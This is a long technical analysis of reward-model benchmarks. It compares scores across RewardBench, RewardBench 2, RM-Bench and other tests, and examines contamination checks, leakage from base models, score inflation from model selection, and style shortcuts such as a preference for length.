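Reward models follow the ImageNet pattern on RewardBench 2, where the older models that scored above 90 on RewardBench lead the rest by almost 16 points, more than they did on RewardBench. The format accounts for the wider lead, since cubing the two groups' average RewardBench scores would predict a lead of about 20 points. On the other five tests the lead nearly vanishes, the pattern Recht and colleagues looked for on ImageNet and didn't find. But their replication copied the original ImageNet test as closely as possible, and none of these five tests is a copy of RewardBench. The lead could have shrunk because the tests measure different skills, because the older models overfit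 RewardBench, or both.

### Comparing the reward model with general judges

RM-Bench gives a more informative comparison with RewardBench because both use pairs, so a change of format can't explain a fall in scores. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes RM-Bench's three answer styles as concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. Malik and colleagues note that RM-Bench draws on the same pool of prompts as RewardBench, so unfamiliar subjects are unlikely to explain a fall either.

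| Scorer | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Change | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model | 94.3 | 67.6 | −26.7 | −19.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 73.1 | −13.6 | −21.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 74.5 | −9.7 | −19.5 |

The judges, GPT-4o and Claude, serve as a comparison group because they are general-purpose models and, as far as is publicly known, their developers didn't choose them for their RewardBench scores. Their scores fell by about 10 to 14 points on RM-Bench, as expected if it is a harder test, but the reward model's score fell by 13 points more than GPT-4o's and 17 more than Claude's. The order of the three also reversed completely, which a difference in difficulty can't produce if both tests measure the same skill.

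This supports the view that the older Skywork model's lead on RewardBench depended on something that doesn't help on RM-Bench, but it doesn't prove that the model overfit to RewardBench. Reward models may have learned from their preference data to favour long, formatted answers, which would lower their scores on RM-Bench even if RewardBench had never existed. *RM-Bench* (2024), the benchmark's own paper, covers nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer. The weakness therefore seems common among reward models rather than specific to those at the top of a leaderboard.

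The older Skywork model has this weakness. It gets 88.9% of pairs right when the correct answer has the more elaborate style and 42.1% when the wrong answer does, which is worse than guessing. But style doesn't fully explain the drop, because the model gets only 71.9% right when both answers have the same style, still 22 points below its RewardBench score.

The judges also differ from the reward model in ways unrelated to RewardBench. They were trained at a much larger scale, and they can compare two answers side by side, while the reward model scores each answer separately. Seeing both answers may help when they differ by one word.

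On RewardBench 2, by contrast, the reward model, GPT-4o and Claude all fall by about 19 points, and GPT-4o falls the most. Without a correction for starting accuracy, that shared drop is weak evidence that the reward model overfit. The reward model arguably should have fallen less, because it started higher and the best-of-four format lowers accurate models' scores less. The cubing formula leaves 8.6 points of its drop unexplained and none of the judges', but this estimate relies on the formula where it fits worst.

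### The same base model with different training data

A better comparison would be with a reward model of the same size and design whose training data had no special connection with RewardBench. Malik and colleagues trained some models that come close to allowing this comparison. The models started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and used the same learning rate and a single pass through the data. Two learned from the Tulu preference mix, about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. Another learned from the roughly 80,000 pairs used to train the older Skywork model, a collection whose developers measured their progress on RewardBench.

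| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix, first model | 78.8 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| Tulu mix, second model | 78.7 | 58.9 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 58.8 |
| Skywork data | 87.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 59.5 |

Switching to the Skywork data raises the RewardBench score by more than 8 points and the RewardBench 2 score by about 6. It does not improve the scores on RM-Bench or PPE Correctness, and it lowers the PPE Preference score by about 2.5 points. Only the training data changed, so differences in model size or in how judges read answers can't explain these results.

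The gain on RewardBench 2 is also concentrated in Focus and Safety, the two domains that most resemble RewardBench's own categories. Malik and colleagues give domain scores for a similar pair of models that made two passes through the data. With the Skywork data, Focus rises from 71.3 to 93.7 and Safety from 81.1 to 88.0, while Factuality, one of the new domains, falls from 74.3 to 62.9. The other three domains change by less than 2 points each.

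This result comes closer than any other evidence here to the definition of overfitting, because a large gain on one benchmark mostly disappears on others. The gain may still reflect real improvement. Spotting answers to the wrong question and preferring refusals of harmful requests are useful skills, and the Skywork data may teach them well, but they may count for little in RM-Bench and PPE scores. The comparison also rests on three training runs, although the two Tulu models agree closely enough on most tests to suggest that an 8-point gap isn't noise.

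### Does a weaker correlation show "metric capture"?

Malik and colleagues offer a more general sign that developers have tuned their models to RewardBench, which is that scores on the two RewardBenches correlate more weakly among outside models. They say this suggests "metric capture", which happens when people optimise a measure for so long that it stops tracking what it was supposed to measure.

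One objection is that the team's three deliberately spoiled models widen the spread of scores, which raises the correlation. Most of the outside models near the top of the leaderboard have similar RewardBench scores.

The published scores allow a rough test of this objection. The table shows how closely RewardBench scores correlate with scores on two newer tests for different groups of models. The "outside models" are the eight older reward models in Liu and colleagues' main results.

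| Group | Models | RewardBench range | Correlation with RewardBench 2 | Correlation with RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own models | 17 | 21.9–89.3 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Without the three spoiled models | 14 | 76.2–89.3 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Team's eight best on RewardBench | 8 | 81.6–89.3 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Outside models | 8 | 89.0–95.1 | 0.84 | 0.07 |

The team's own models lose most of their advantage as the range narrows. Over a range similar to that of the outside models, their correlation with RewardBench 2 is 0.64, lower than the outside models' 0.84. So the objection is right, at least for these models, that a narrow range is enough to explain a weaker correlation between the two RewardBenches. For RM-Bench, the outside models still have a weaker correlation, with almost none, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size between two groups of eight.

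One version of the test doesn't depend on the spread of scores. If outside developers have tuned their models to RewardBench, an outside model should do worse on new tests than one of the team's models with the same RewardBench score. Four of the team's models score between 88.3 and 89.3 on RewardBench and average 70.3 on RewardBench 2. Three of the outside models (OffsetBias, InternLM2-20B and ArmoRM) score between 89.0 and 90.4 on RewardBench but average 62.5 on RewardBench 2.

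That 8-point difference is consistent with metric capture, but it has other possible causes. The team built its models on newer base models, and it used RewardBench 2 scores to decide how many passes to make through the data, which gives its models a small advantage on that test. The team didn't use RM-Bench this way, and the difference disappears there, with the outside models averaging 70.9 and the team's models 69.8.

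## Checking training data and model selection for benchmark leakage

Comparing scores can show that a model does better on RewardBench than on other tests, but not why. Finding the cause requires checking its training data and how its developers chose the final model. The older Skywork model is the best-documented case, because its developers published their preference data and retrained the model after the RewardBench team found test prompts in that data.

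### How an overlap check works

The usual check looks for long runs of words that occur in both the test and the training data. Nathan Lambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, published the script he used to compare Skywork's data with RewardBench, of which he is the lead author. The script does four things:

1. It collects the 2,985 RewardBench prompts and the first user message of every training pair.
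2. It lists every run of 7 to 13 consecutive words in each prompt.
3. It counts the runs that each training prompt shares with each test prompt.
4. It deletes every training pair whose prompt shares at least one run with any test prompt.

The developer then retrains the model on the remaining pairs, with the same settings, and compares the scores.

One shared run of seven words is enough for a match. The longer runs only help to rank the matches. If two prompts share a single passage of L words, with L at least 13 and no repeated phrases, that passage contains L − 6 runs of seven words, L − 7 runs of eight, and so on down to L − 12 runs of thirteen:

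$$\text{shared runs} = (L-6) + (L-7) + \dots + (L-12) = 7L - 63$$

One of Lambert's matches, a prompt that asks the model to act as a novelist, has a count of 350, which corresponds to a shared passage of 59 words. That is far too long for a coincidence. A count of 1 is much weaker evidence. "Express your answer in simplest radical form" is seven words long, so two unrelated maths problems that both end with it would match. The script's word counter also ignores single characters by default, including variables such as x and numbers below ten, so two algebra problems with different digits can look identical. The check therefore produces false alarms, especially in mathematics.

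### The overlap in Skywork's data

Liu and colleagues ran the script on their own data and on two other popular preference datasets:

| Preference dataset | Training prompts that match | RewardBench prompts that match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |

For version 0.1, the 673 matches come to 23% of RewardBench. The true share may be slightly lower, because the script checks Skywork's source datasets one at a time and counts a test prompt again if it matches in a second source. Maths and code account for 530 of the matches. The 297 code matches probably represent only about 50 different problems, because RewardBench's code section repeats the same problems in six programming languages and each language has 44 to 53 matches.

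Nearly all the matching training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. Its developers gave Llama 3.1 405B Instruct an empty chat template and had the model generate the user's question. Lambert wrote that he would never have expected contamination in a Magpie dataset. He suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of RewardBench's prompts and that the model was reproducing them from memory. Some of those prompts had circulated for a long time, since LLMBar, one of RewardBench's sources, took part of its material from Alpaca, a popular training set. Neither Lambert nor Liu and colleagues traced the exact origin of the contamination.

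The check covers only prompts, and having seen a prompt may not help a reward model. RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two particular answers, and the Magpie pairs contain different answers, written by Llama and ranked by ArmoRM. A model that has seen a maths problem with two Llama solutions may have learned the correct result, which would help it judge the benchmark's answers. For the novelist prompt, it could have memorised very little that would help.

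Liu and colleagues deleted the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, about 5,000 out of 82,000, to make version 0.2. They then retrained both of their reward models:

| Model | Data | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | version 0.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | version 0.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | version 0.1 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
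| Llama 3.1 8B | version 0.2 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |

### Why the scores rose after cleaning

The scores rose by 0.5 and 0.6 points, but they should have fallen if the leaked prompts had been helping. This suggests that the contamination was harmless but doesn't prove it.

The rise probably means very little. The RewardBench average has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and retraining adds more random variation. Only Safety and Reasoning improved for both models. The 27B model's 1.5-point fall on Chat Hard amounts to seven pairs.

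Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the deleted pairs conflicted with RewardBench's labels. They found nothing unusual when they read the matching prompts, but they left a thorough study of the chosen and rejected answers for later. If they are right, decontamination had the unexpected effect of moving the training data closer to RewardBench's labels.

The comparison also could hardly have detected an effect from leakage. Version 0.2 still matches 460 test prompts, and the cleaning removed the last match for only 213 others. At its error rate of 5.7%, the retrained model would get about 12 of those 213 wrong, so memorising all of them would have raised the score by only about 0.4 points.

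Liu and colleagues also ran a stricter version that deleted every pair with a matching prompt. They report "virtually identical" results after "minimal hyperparameter tuning", but don't list the scores. By the same arithmetic, this deletion could have lowered the score by up to about 1.3 points, so the absence of a visible drop is better evidence here. Preference 700K also gives reason to doubt that shared prompts produced Skywork's lead. It matches more of RewardBench than Skywork's data does, but the same 27B base model reaches only 88.1 when trained on it. This literal overlap seems to have added at most a point to the older Skywork model's score, so it can't explain a 19-point drop on RewardBench 2.

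Developers should report both the share of training data that matches a benchmark and the share of the benchmark that is matched, because the two can differ widely. Version 0.2 removed 92% of the matching training prompts but cleared only 32% of the matching test prompts. Its 445 remaining matches are 0.6% of the training pairs, but they match 15% of RewardBench. Developers often publish only the share of training data that matches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a scan of all training data for eight-word runs from 208 benchmarks and the removal of matches for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. The highest match rate was 0.026% of documents, which in a very large corpus could still cover a good part of a small test.

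### Leaks that word matching misses

Word matching finds only copied text. Zhilin Wang (2025), lead author on one of the datasets in Skywork's collection, points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that a language model can easily rephrase a prompt so that no long run of matching words remains. In multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options or writing "a." instead of "A)" can be enough to avoid a match.

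Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied reworded copies of benchmark items in the training of ordinary language models. They searched the whole post-training dataset of Olmo 3, an open model, for items with the same content as a benchmark item but different wording. They then trained models on natural and synthetic reworded copies. Scores rose on held-out items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items merely on similar topics produced no such gain. At realistic contamination rates, reworded copies raised scores on held-out items about as much as exact copies, or more.

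That finding matters for interpreting the Skywork reruns because deleting every seven-word match leaves reworded versions in place. Those could raise scores across RewardBench, even on prompts with no counterpart in the training data. Nobody has shown that this happened with Skywork's data. One could check by searching the data by meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar content), and then retraining without the near-copies.

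A leak can also come from the language model that developers turn into a reward model. Cleaning the preference pairs doesn't remove what that model learned earlier. Skywork's 8B reward model, for example, is built on Llama 3.1 8B. If Lambert is right about Llama 3.1 405B, the 8B model may have been trained on the same prompts.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence of such leaks in recent base models. The researchers gave four public models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the test with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched. By this rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had leaked 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming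 problems, and MiMo-V2.5-Base 74%. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base were 9% and 7%.

RewardBench's coding pairs come from an extension of HumanEval, so a reward model whose base model has memorised the reference solutions could recognise the working version in a pair without finding the bug in the other. An overlap check on the preference data would not detect this. It is only a possibility, since Qin and colleagues tested base models, not reward models.

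Their remedy is a contamination-adjusted score, the Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked item as wrong but keeps it in the total. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's falls only from 78.0 to 76.5.

The adjusted score works as a cautious lower limit, but it is a poor estimate of skill, because a model might have solved many leaked items anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ERNIE scores 91.2 and its adjusted score is 17.2. The probe found 80.1% of the items leaked, so the model answered 17.2 of the remaining 19.9 percentage points correctly:

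$$\frac{17.2}{19.9} = 86\% \text{ on items not found leaked}, \qquad \frac{91.2 - 17.2}{80.1} = 92\% \text{ on leaked items}$$

The difference is 6 points, far less than the 74 that the adjustment removes. Even the 86% may be too high, since a model can have trained on an item without reproducing it when prompted. False alarms also occur. In WinoGrande, a test made of nearly identical sentence pairs, all four models appear to leak 13% to 14% of the items only because one sentence in a pair can be guessed from the other.

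For a reward model, it would be most useful to publish accuracy separately for matched and unmatched test prompts, alongside the lower limit found by counting every match as wrong. If the first Skywork 27B model got matched and unmatched prompts right equally often, counting all 673 matches as wrong would cut its score from about 94 to about 73, but 73 shouldn't be taken as its real ability. The separate accuracies would be more informative and would need no retraining, but Liu and colleagues don't give them.

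Checking a model's training data for leaked questions is more reliable than inspecting the finished model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* and found that most did little better than guessing when a reasoning model had trained on leaked questions in its final stage of training.

### Training data built like the test

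Even a perfect search for leaked items would miss training data that resembles a benchmark but contains none of its items. Language models write many of the answers in preference datasets and reward-model benchmarks, and *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) raises this as a contamination concern for both RewardBench and RM-Bench. Two teams that use similar models and recipes can produce very similar wrong answers without copying from each other.

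The training runs by Malik and colleagues offer the best evidence on this. With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the starting model, replacing the Tulu data with Skywork's raised Focus by 22 points and lowered Factuality by 11. The researchers repeated the comparison with four other starting models and also trained on the two datasets combined. These are the averages over all five:

| Training data | Factuality | Precise instruction following | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
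|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 72.8 | 36.1 | 63.2 | 81.9 | 73.7 | 57.6 |
| Skywork | 61.9 | 37.1 | 63.0 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 59.9 |
| Both | 74.8 | 41.3 | 63.1 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 70.3 |

With every starting model, training on the Skywork data produced higher scores on Focus (by 7 to 22 points) and Safety (by 5 to 9), and lower scores on Factuality (by 8 to 13). The five results aren't fully independent, because four of the starting models descend from the same Llama model. Malik and colleagues also kept only the best of several runs for each combination. Still, a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

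One possible explanation is how the training data was built. Focus and RewardBench's Chat Hard both use wrong answers that read well but respond to a slightly altered prompt. Skywork's collection includes 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, whose developers wanted to stop reward models from favouring length and polish. They had strong models write rejected answers that look well formed but contain specific errors. Another 6,709 pairs come from WildGuardMix. As in RewardBench's safety pairs, the preferred response is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if the request is harmless.

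Suppose a prompt asks how to store basil for the winter, and the rejected answer explains how to grow basil in winter. A reward model could learn to judge whether an answer addresses the request, or it could learn a shortcut, such as checking whether the answer repeats "store". Either method would work on thousands of pairs made this way and on Focus. Only the first would catch an answer that starts with storage and repeats all the right words but then switches to explaining how to grow basil.

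There is a good case that the data teaches the real skill. The Focus prompts were new, and their answers came from eight different models, so a reward model couldn't rely on one model's writing style. OffsetBias was also meant to teach reward models to spot answers to the wrong question, and a developer who wants that skill should use such data. Training on the combined dataset keeps most of the gain on Focus and brings Factuality back to the Tulu level. This suggests that the Skywork data has too few examples of factual errors, but doesn't damage a model's ability to learn from them.

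The Skywork data brought no gain on RM-Bench or PPE Correctness when the starting model stayed the same, which suggests a narrower effect. The maths results also suggest this. About a third of the Skywork pairs are maths problems, and the 27B model trained on them reached 98.1 on RewardBench's Reasoning category, but the Skywork data does no better than Tulu on RewardBench 2's Math domain. A fair test of Focus would measure the same skill using wrong answers produced in a different way. For example, researchers could collect real chatbot answers that users had rejected as off topic and pair them with good ones. If the 15-point average advantage remained, the data would have taught the skill, but if it mostly disappeared, the models would have learned to recognise one kind of wrong answer.

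### Choosing models by their public score

Test information can also influence a model through its developers' choices. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcut-taking by AI agents, lists repeated queries to the same held-out test as one way an evaluation can leak. Developers learn a little about the test from each query and act on what they learn.

Suppose N models have the same true score. The expected score of the best one is roughly:

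$$\text{best score} \approx \text{true score} + c_N \times \text{standard error} \times \sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

Here c_N is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the models' chance errors. The table gives the inflation when ρ is 0, meaning that those errors are unrelated. The middle column uses a standard error of 0.5 points for RewardBench, and the last uses 1.2 points for RewardBench 2, treating its Ties domain as ordinary accuracy.

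| Equal models compared | c_N | Inflation on RewardBench | Inflation on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 188 | 2.72 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The last row is plausible because item-level results for 188 models on RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) are public. Models that share training data also share mistakes, and at ρ = 0.75 all these figures halve. A model is more likely to come first by luck on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor, because three of RewardBench 2's six equally weighted domains have fewer than 200 prompts.

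The first Skywork paper documents several such choices. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions by RewardBench score and called the standard Bradley-Terry loss the best, at 93.8. The runner-up scored 93.7, and the top five were within half a point of each other. A single Chat pair moves the average by 0.07 points, so this ranking is mostly luck. Choosing the standard loss did no harm, but the comparison gives little reason to prefer it to the next four.

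The choice of data had a larger effect. The 27B model scored 92.6 when trained on all 378,000 pairs the team had collected and 93.8 when trained on the selected 80,000. After the release, the team inspected the pairs by hand and filtered them with several language models. Training on the 66,000 that remained raised the score to 96.3, and adding 20,000 pairs from the Magpie data they had discarded earlier raised it to 96.8. The team had doubts about this last model and did not release it, because they wanted to test it further in their own RLHF training first.

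The kind of luck shown in the table can't account for a rise from 93.8 to 96.8 over a few attempts. The new data must have been better in general or better suited to RewardBench. Selecting by score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose 40 datasets produce equally good reward models, but their fit to RewardBench varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. Adding the sampling error of 0.5 gives a combined deviation of 2.06, so the highest score is inflated by 2.16 × 2.06, or about 4.5 points. Making RewardBench ten times as large would only reduce this to 4.3 points, because more items of the same kind would favor the same datasets.

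Selection also happens across teams. Once a dataset or model reaches the top of a leaderboard, other developers build on it and carry over whatever suited the benchmark. That helps explain why 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench have a common base model or very similar training data. Liu and colleagues cite the first Skywork paper for that base model. A developer who starts from a Skywork model trained on version 0.1 could check new data for overlap, find none and still inherit the overlap from version 0.1, so the check has to cover the parent model's training data too.

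Checking training data for leakage requires developers to publish it. Lambert added a flag to the RewardBench leaderboard for models known to have trained on the contaminated Skywork set. Zhilin Wang objects that this gives developers a reason to hide their training data, because a model can't be flagged if its data is secret. The 40 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2 were unreleased when he wrote in July 2025, so outsiders couldn't check them for overlap. He proposes labelling every model on a leaderboard by how much its developers disclose, and keeping some test data secret. Secret test data would prevent direct copying, though developers could still use the scores to choose between models if allowed unlimited submissions.

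Yue and colleagues used 28% of RewardBench 2's items outside Ties to tune their judging instructions. Scoring judges only on the other items avoids the inflation that comes from picking the best version of the instructions. With these instructions, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 57.0 to 70.5. With a simpler set, made without searching over many versions, it reached 62.9.

Holding items out in this way doesn't separate better judgment from familiarity with the benchmark, because the held-out items were built by the same process as the rest. Qwen3-8B gained most on Safety, where the right answer depends on the benchmark's own refusal policy, rising from 69.6 to 93.3. Yue and colleagues report that their instructions also help other judges and carry over to related domains. Even so, a comparison between such a judge and a model that never used RewardBench 2 should use a different test.

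## Checking for shortcuts and narrow prompts

A reward model's test score can be inflated even when the developer keeps every test item out of the training data and chooses models honestly. This happens when some feature tends to go with the better answer in both the training data and the test, and is easier to learn than quality itself. Length is the usual example. In open preference datasets, the longer answer is chosen 56% to 63% of the time, according to figures quoted in *Patterning in Practice*. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length.

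Suppose a reward model always picks the longer of two answers. It scores 60% on a test where the better answer is longer in 60% of pairs, and 40% on a test where the better answer is longer in 40% of pairs. Its score drops 20 points even though no test items leaked into its training data and the model didn't change.

### Artefacts in RewardBench

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that RewardBench is no longer relevant for comparing the best reward models, partly because some of its pairs contain giveaways. In the maths pairs, the correct solutions put the final result in a box, using the LaTeX command \boxed{}, while the wrong ones write it after the words "# Answer". A reward model can therefore pick the correct solution by preferring boxed results, without assessing the mathematics.

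If this pattern held in all 447 maths pairs, the box rule would score 100% on them. Maths makes up half of the Reasoning category, and Reasoning makes up a quarter of the four-category average, so compared with guessing the rule would be worth:

$$50 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6.25 \text{ points}$$

That is more than the 4.9-point spread among the 14 older reward models that scored above 90 on RewardBench. It would also help explain why a very small reward model beat GPT-4 Turbo on these pairs, and why the older Skywork model did so much worse on RewardBench 2's Math domain than on Reasoning. Kim and colleagues (2024) built the RewardMATH benchmark to test mathematical judgment more robustly. It compares one correct solution with several wrong ones from different language models, so a single formatting quirk is less likely to decide every comparison.

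A different flaw in some Chat Hard items is that GPT-4 decided which answer was better. A reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences can gain points on these items by reproducing those preferences, including the mistaken ones, and a model trained on human choices can lose points for disagreeing with GPT-4. This matters only where GPT-4 and careful human readers would disagree, and it is unclear how often that happens.

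Wang and colleagues also object that the Chat pairs compare answers from different models, so the answers differ in style as well as quality. They evaluate their own reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench instead, where they beat the previous leaders by about 10 points. This gives them some interest in retiring RewardBench, but anyone can check their claim about the boxes by reading the maths pairs.

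### How RM-Bench separates content from style

RM-Bench deliberately breaks the link between style and correctness. For its chat pairs, GPT-4o writes the correct answer, and the benchmark's developers insert an error to make the wrong one, so both start out in the same style. People check that the correct answer is right and the altered one is wrong. A language model then rewrites each answer in two plainer styles, one of them short.

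The resulting nine comparisons fall into three levels of difficulty. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, the styles match in the three Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three Hard ones. A reward model whose scores depended only on content would be equally accurate at all three levels.

A rough model helps to read the results. Let c be the average push that a reward model gets from content towards the correct answer, and s the push it gets from style towards the more elaborate one, both measured against random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Then, with Φ again the cumulative normal curve:

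$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(c+s), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(c), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(c-s)$$

The Normal score gives c, and half the distance between the Easy and Hard scores on the normal scale gives s. A model falls below 50% on Hard when s is larger than c. This calculation ignores differences between subjects and between small and large style gaps, but it fits the older Skywork model reasonably well.

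The table lists that model beside one from *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and two that Wang and colleagues trained on different parts of their own data.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content (c) | Style (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained on GPT-4o's choices | 91.9 | 62.3 | 13.6 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
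| Llama 3.3 70B, English data | 92.1 | 85.7 | 71.1 | 1.07 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multilingual data | 86.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 | 1.05 | 0.13 |

The older Skywork model responds more strongly to style than to content, which is why it does worse than guessing on Hard. The small Qwen model is an extreme case, getting only 13.6% of the Hard pairs right. Zhou and colleagues collected answers to Skywork's prompts from a variety of models and trained Qwen on GPT-4o's choices between pairs of them. GPT-4o itself gets 48.2% in the same paper, so Qwen is far more biased than the model that labeled its training data. Answers from different models often differ in length and formatting as well as quality, and formatting may be much easier than quality for a small model to learn.

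This student's weakness also shows in RewardBench's own categories. It scores 93.3 on Chat, which mostly compares strong models' answers with weaker ones, and 37.7 on Chat Hard, where the wrong answer is often the more fluent one. The gap isn't visible in the 70.3 average, so it's worth checking the category scores before drawing conclusions from a RewardBench total.

The two Llama models judge content almost equally well, but answer length affects the English one much more. When both answers are short, the English model picks the correct one 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. When only the wrong answer is long, the English model's accuracy falls to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's falls only to 78.3%.

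But style is sometimes part of what a reward model should judge. Wang and colleagues told the annotators of their coding data to reward helpful comments and good coding style as well as working code. A reward model trained only on this data scores 94.0 on Easy and 52.2 on Hard. By RM-Bench's standard it is badly biased, but many programmers would want a reward model that prefers well-commented code. A low Hard score is a serious fault in a model meant to judge correctness, but it matters less if the model is meant to judge which of two correct programs people would rather maintain.

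RM-Bench can only detect shortcuts based on the features it was designed to vary. In *reWordBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues rewrite the inputs of existing test pairs in ways that don't change which answer is better, so a reward model that judges content should still prefer the same answer. They found that even small changes could greatly reduce the accuracy of leading reward models, in some cases to below chance. The same method could test whether reward models rely on the boxes in RewardBench's maths pairs, by putting both final answers in the same format and counting how many verdicts change.

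### Removing a bias by reweighting the training data

If the bias comes from the training data, changing the data might remove it. *Patterning in Practice* describes an attempt to do this without collecting new pairs. The researchers trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on Skywork's version 0.2 data and estimated how giving more weight to each of the about 74,500 training pairs would change the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits. They then solved for weights that would raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained the model with those weights. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs.

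| Gemma 2 9B reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| New weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |

These are averages over five training runs. The Hard score rises by 14.2 points, but the Easy score falls by 14.0. In the rough model, the effect of style drops from 0.67 to 0.23, while the effect of content stays about the same (0.54 before, 0.50 after). The reweighting removed most of the shortcut but didn't make the reward model better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A developer could still want this trade-off, because a language model trained against the reward model would gain less by padding its answers.

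The method had one bad side effect, on harmless requests, where the correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is a needless refusal. Easy accuracy on these requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred response was a long answer and the rejected one was a short refusal. The method had treated these pairs as length bias and cut their average weight to 0.27, but length was a useful cue in them because refusals are usually shorter than answers. Setting their weights back to 1 reduced the drop in Easy accuracy from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain on Hard.

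A version that set separate targets for each subject avoided this collapse. It raised the Hard score by 10.2 points and the RM-Bench average by 1.7, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3.

RM-Bench isn't an independent test of these gains, because losses on it determined the weights. The researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, yet scores there still fell. Gaining on one benchmark while losing on the other looks a lot like overfitting to RM-Bench, although the Hard split may measure something that RewardBench 2 largely doesn't. The weights also raised Hard scores for other Gemma models, by 16.0 points for the 2B model and 13.6 for the 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

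### The same base model with better data

Liu and colleagues suspected that open reward models did badly on newer tests because their preference data was too narrow, was labeled by language models, or lacked quality control. So they built a much larger and cleaner dataset, SynPref-40M, which contains 40 million pairs, and kept 26 million of them for training.

Comparing two 8B Skywork models tests the effect of the data, because both start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and use the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The first was trained on the roughly 80,000 pairs of version 0.2, and the second on the 26 million pairs.

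| Test | Version 0.2 data | 26 million curated pairs | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 | 3.3 | 48% |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 12.3 | 44% |
| PPE Preference | 62.2 | 77.3 | 15.1 | 40% |
| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 80.0 | 17.1 | 46% |
| RMB | 66.6 | 86.4 | 19.8 | 59% |
| PPE Correctness | 62.5 | 83.4 | 20.9 | 56% |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 92.8 | 28.1 | 80% |

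RewardBench shows by far the smallest gain in points, mostly because the earlier score was only 6.9 points below the maximum. The new data still removed about half of the errors there, much as it did on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench.

The comparison also shows that the newer tests aren't too hard for a model of this size, since the same base model can reach 80% or more on most of them. Even the smallest model in the new series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 74.4 on RM-Bench, against 67.6 for the older 27B Skywork model. But it trails the Skywork model by 9 points on RewardBench and by 14 on RewardBench 2.

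The 28-point gain on RM-Bench is probably overstated, however, because the version 0.2 model has a strangely low Easy score of 70.5, below its own Normal score. *Patterning in Practice* trained the same base model on the same data and got 86.2 on Easy, with very similar Normal and Hard scores, for an average of 68.1. The 8B model trained on version 0.1 averaged 71.8. Measured against these two baselines, the gain is 21 to 25 points, which is still very large.

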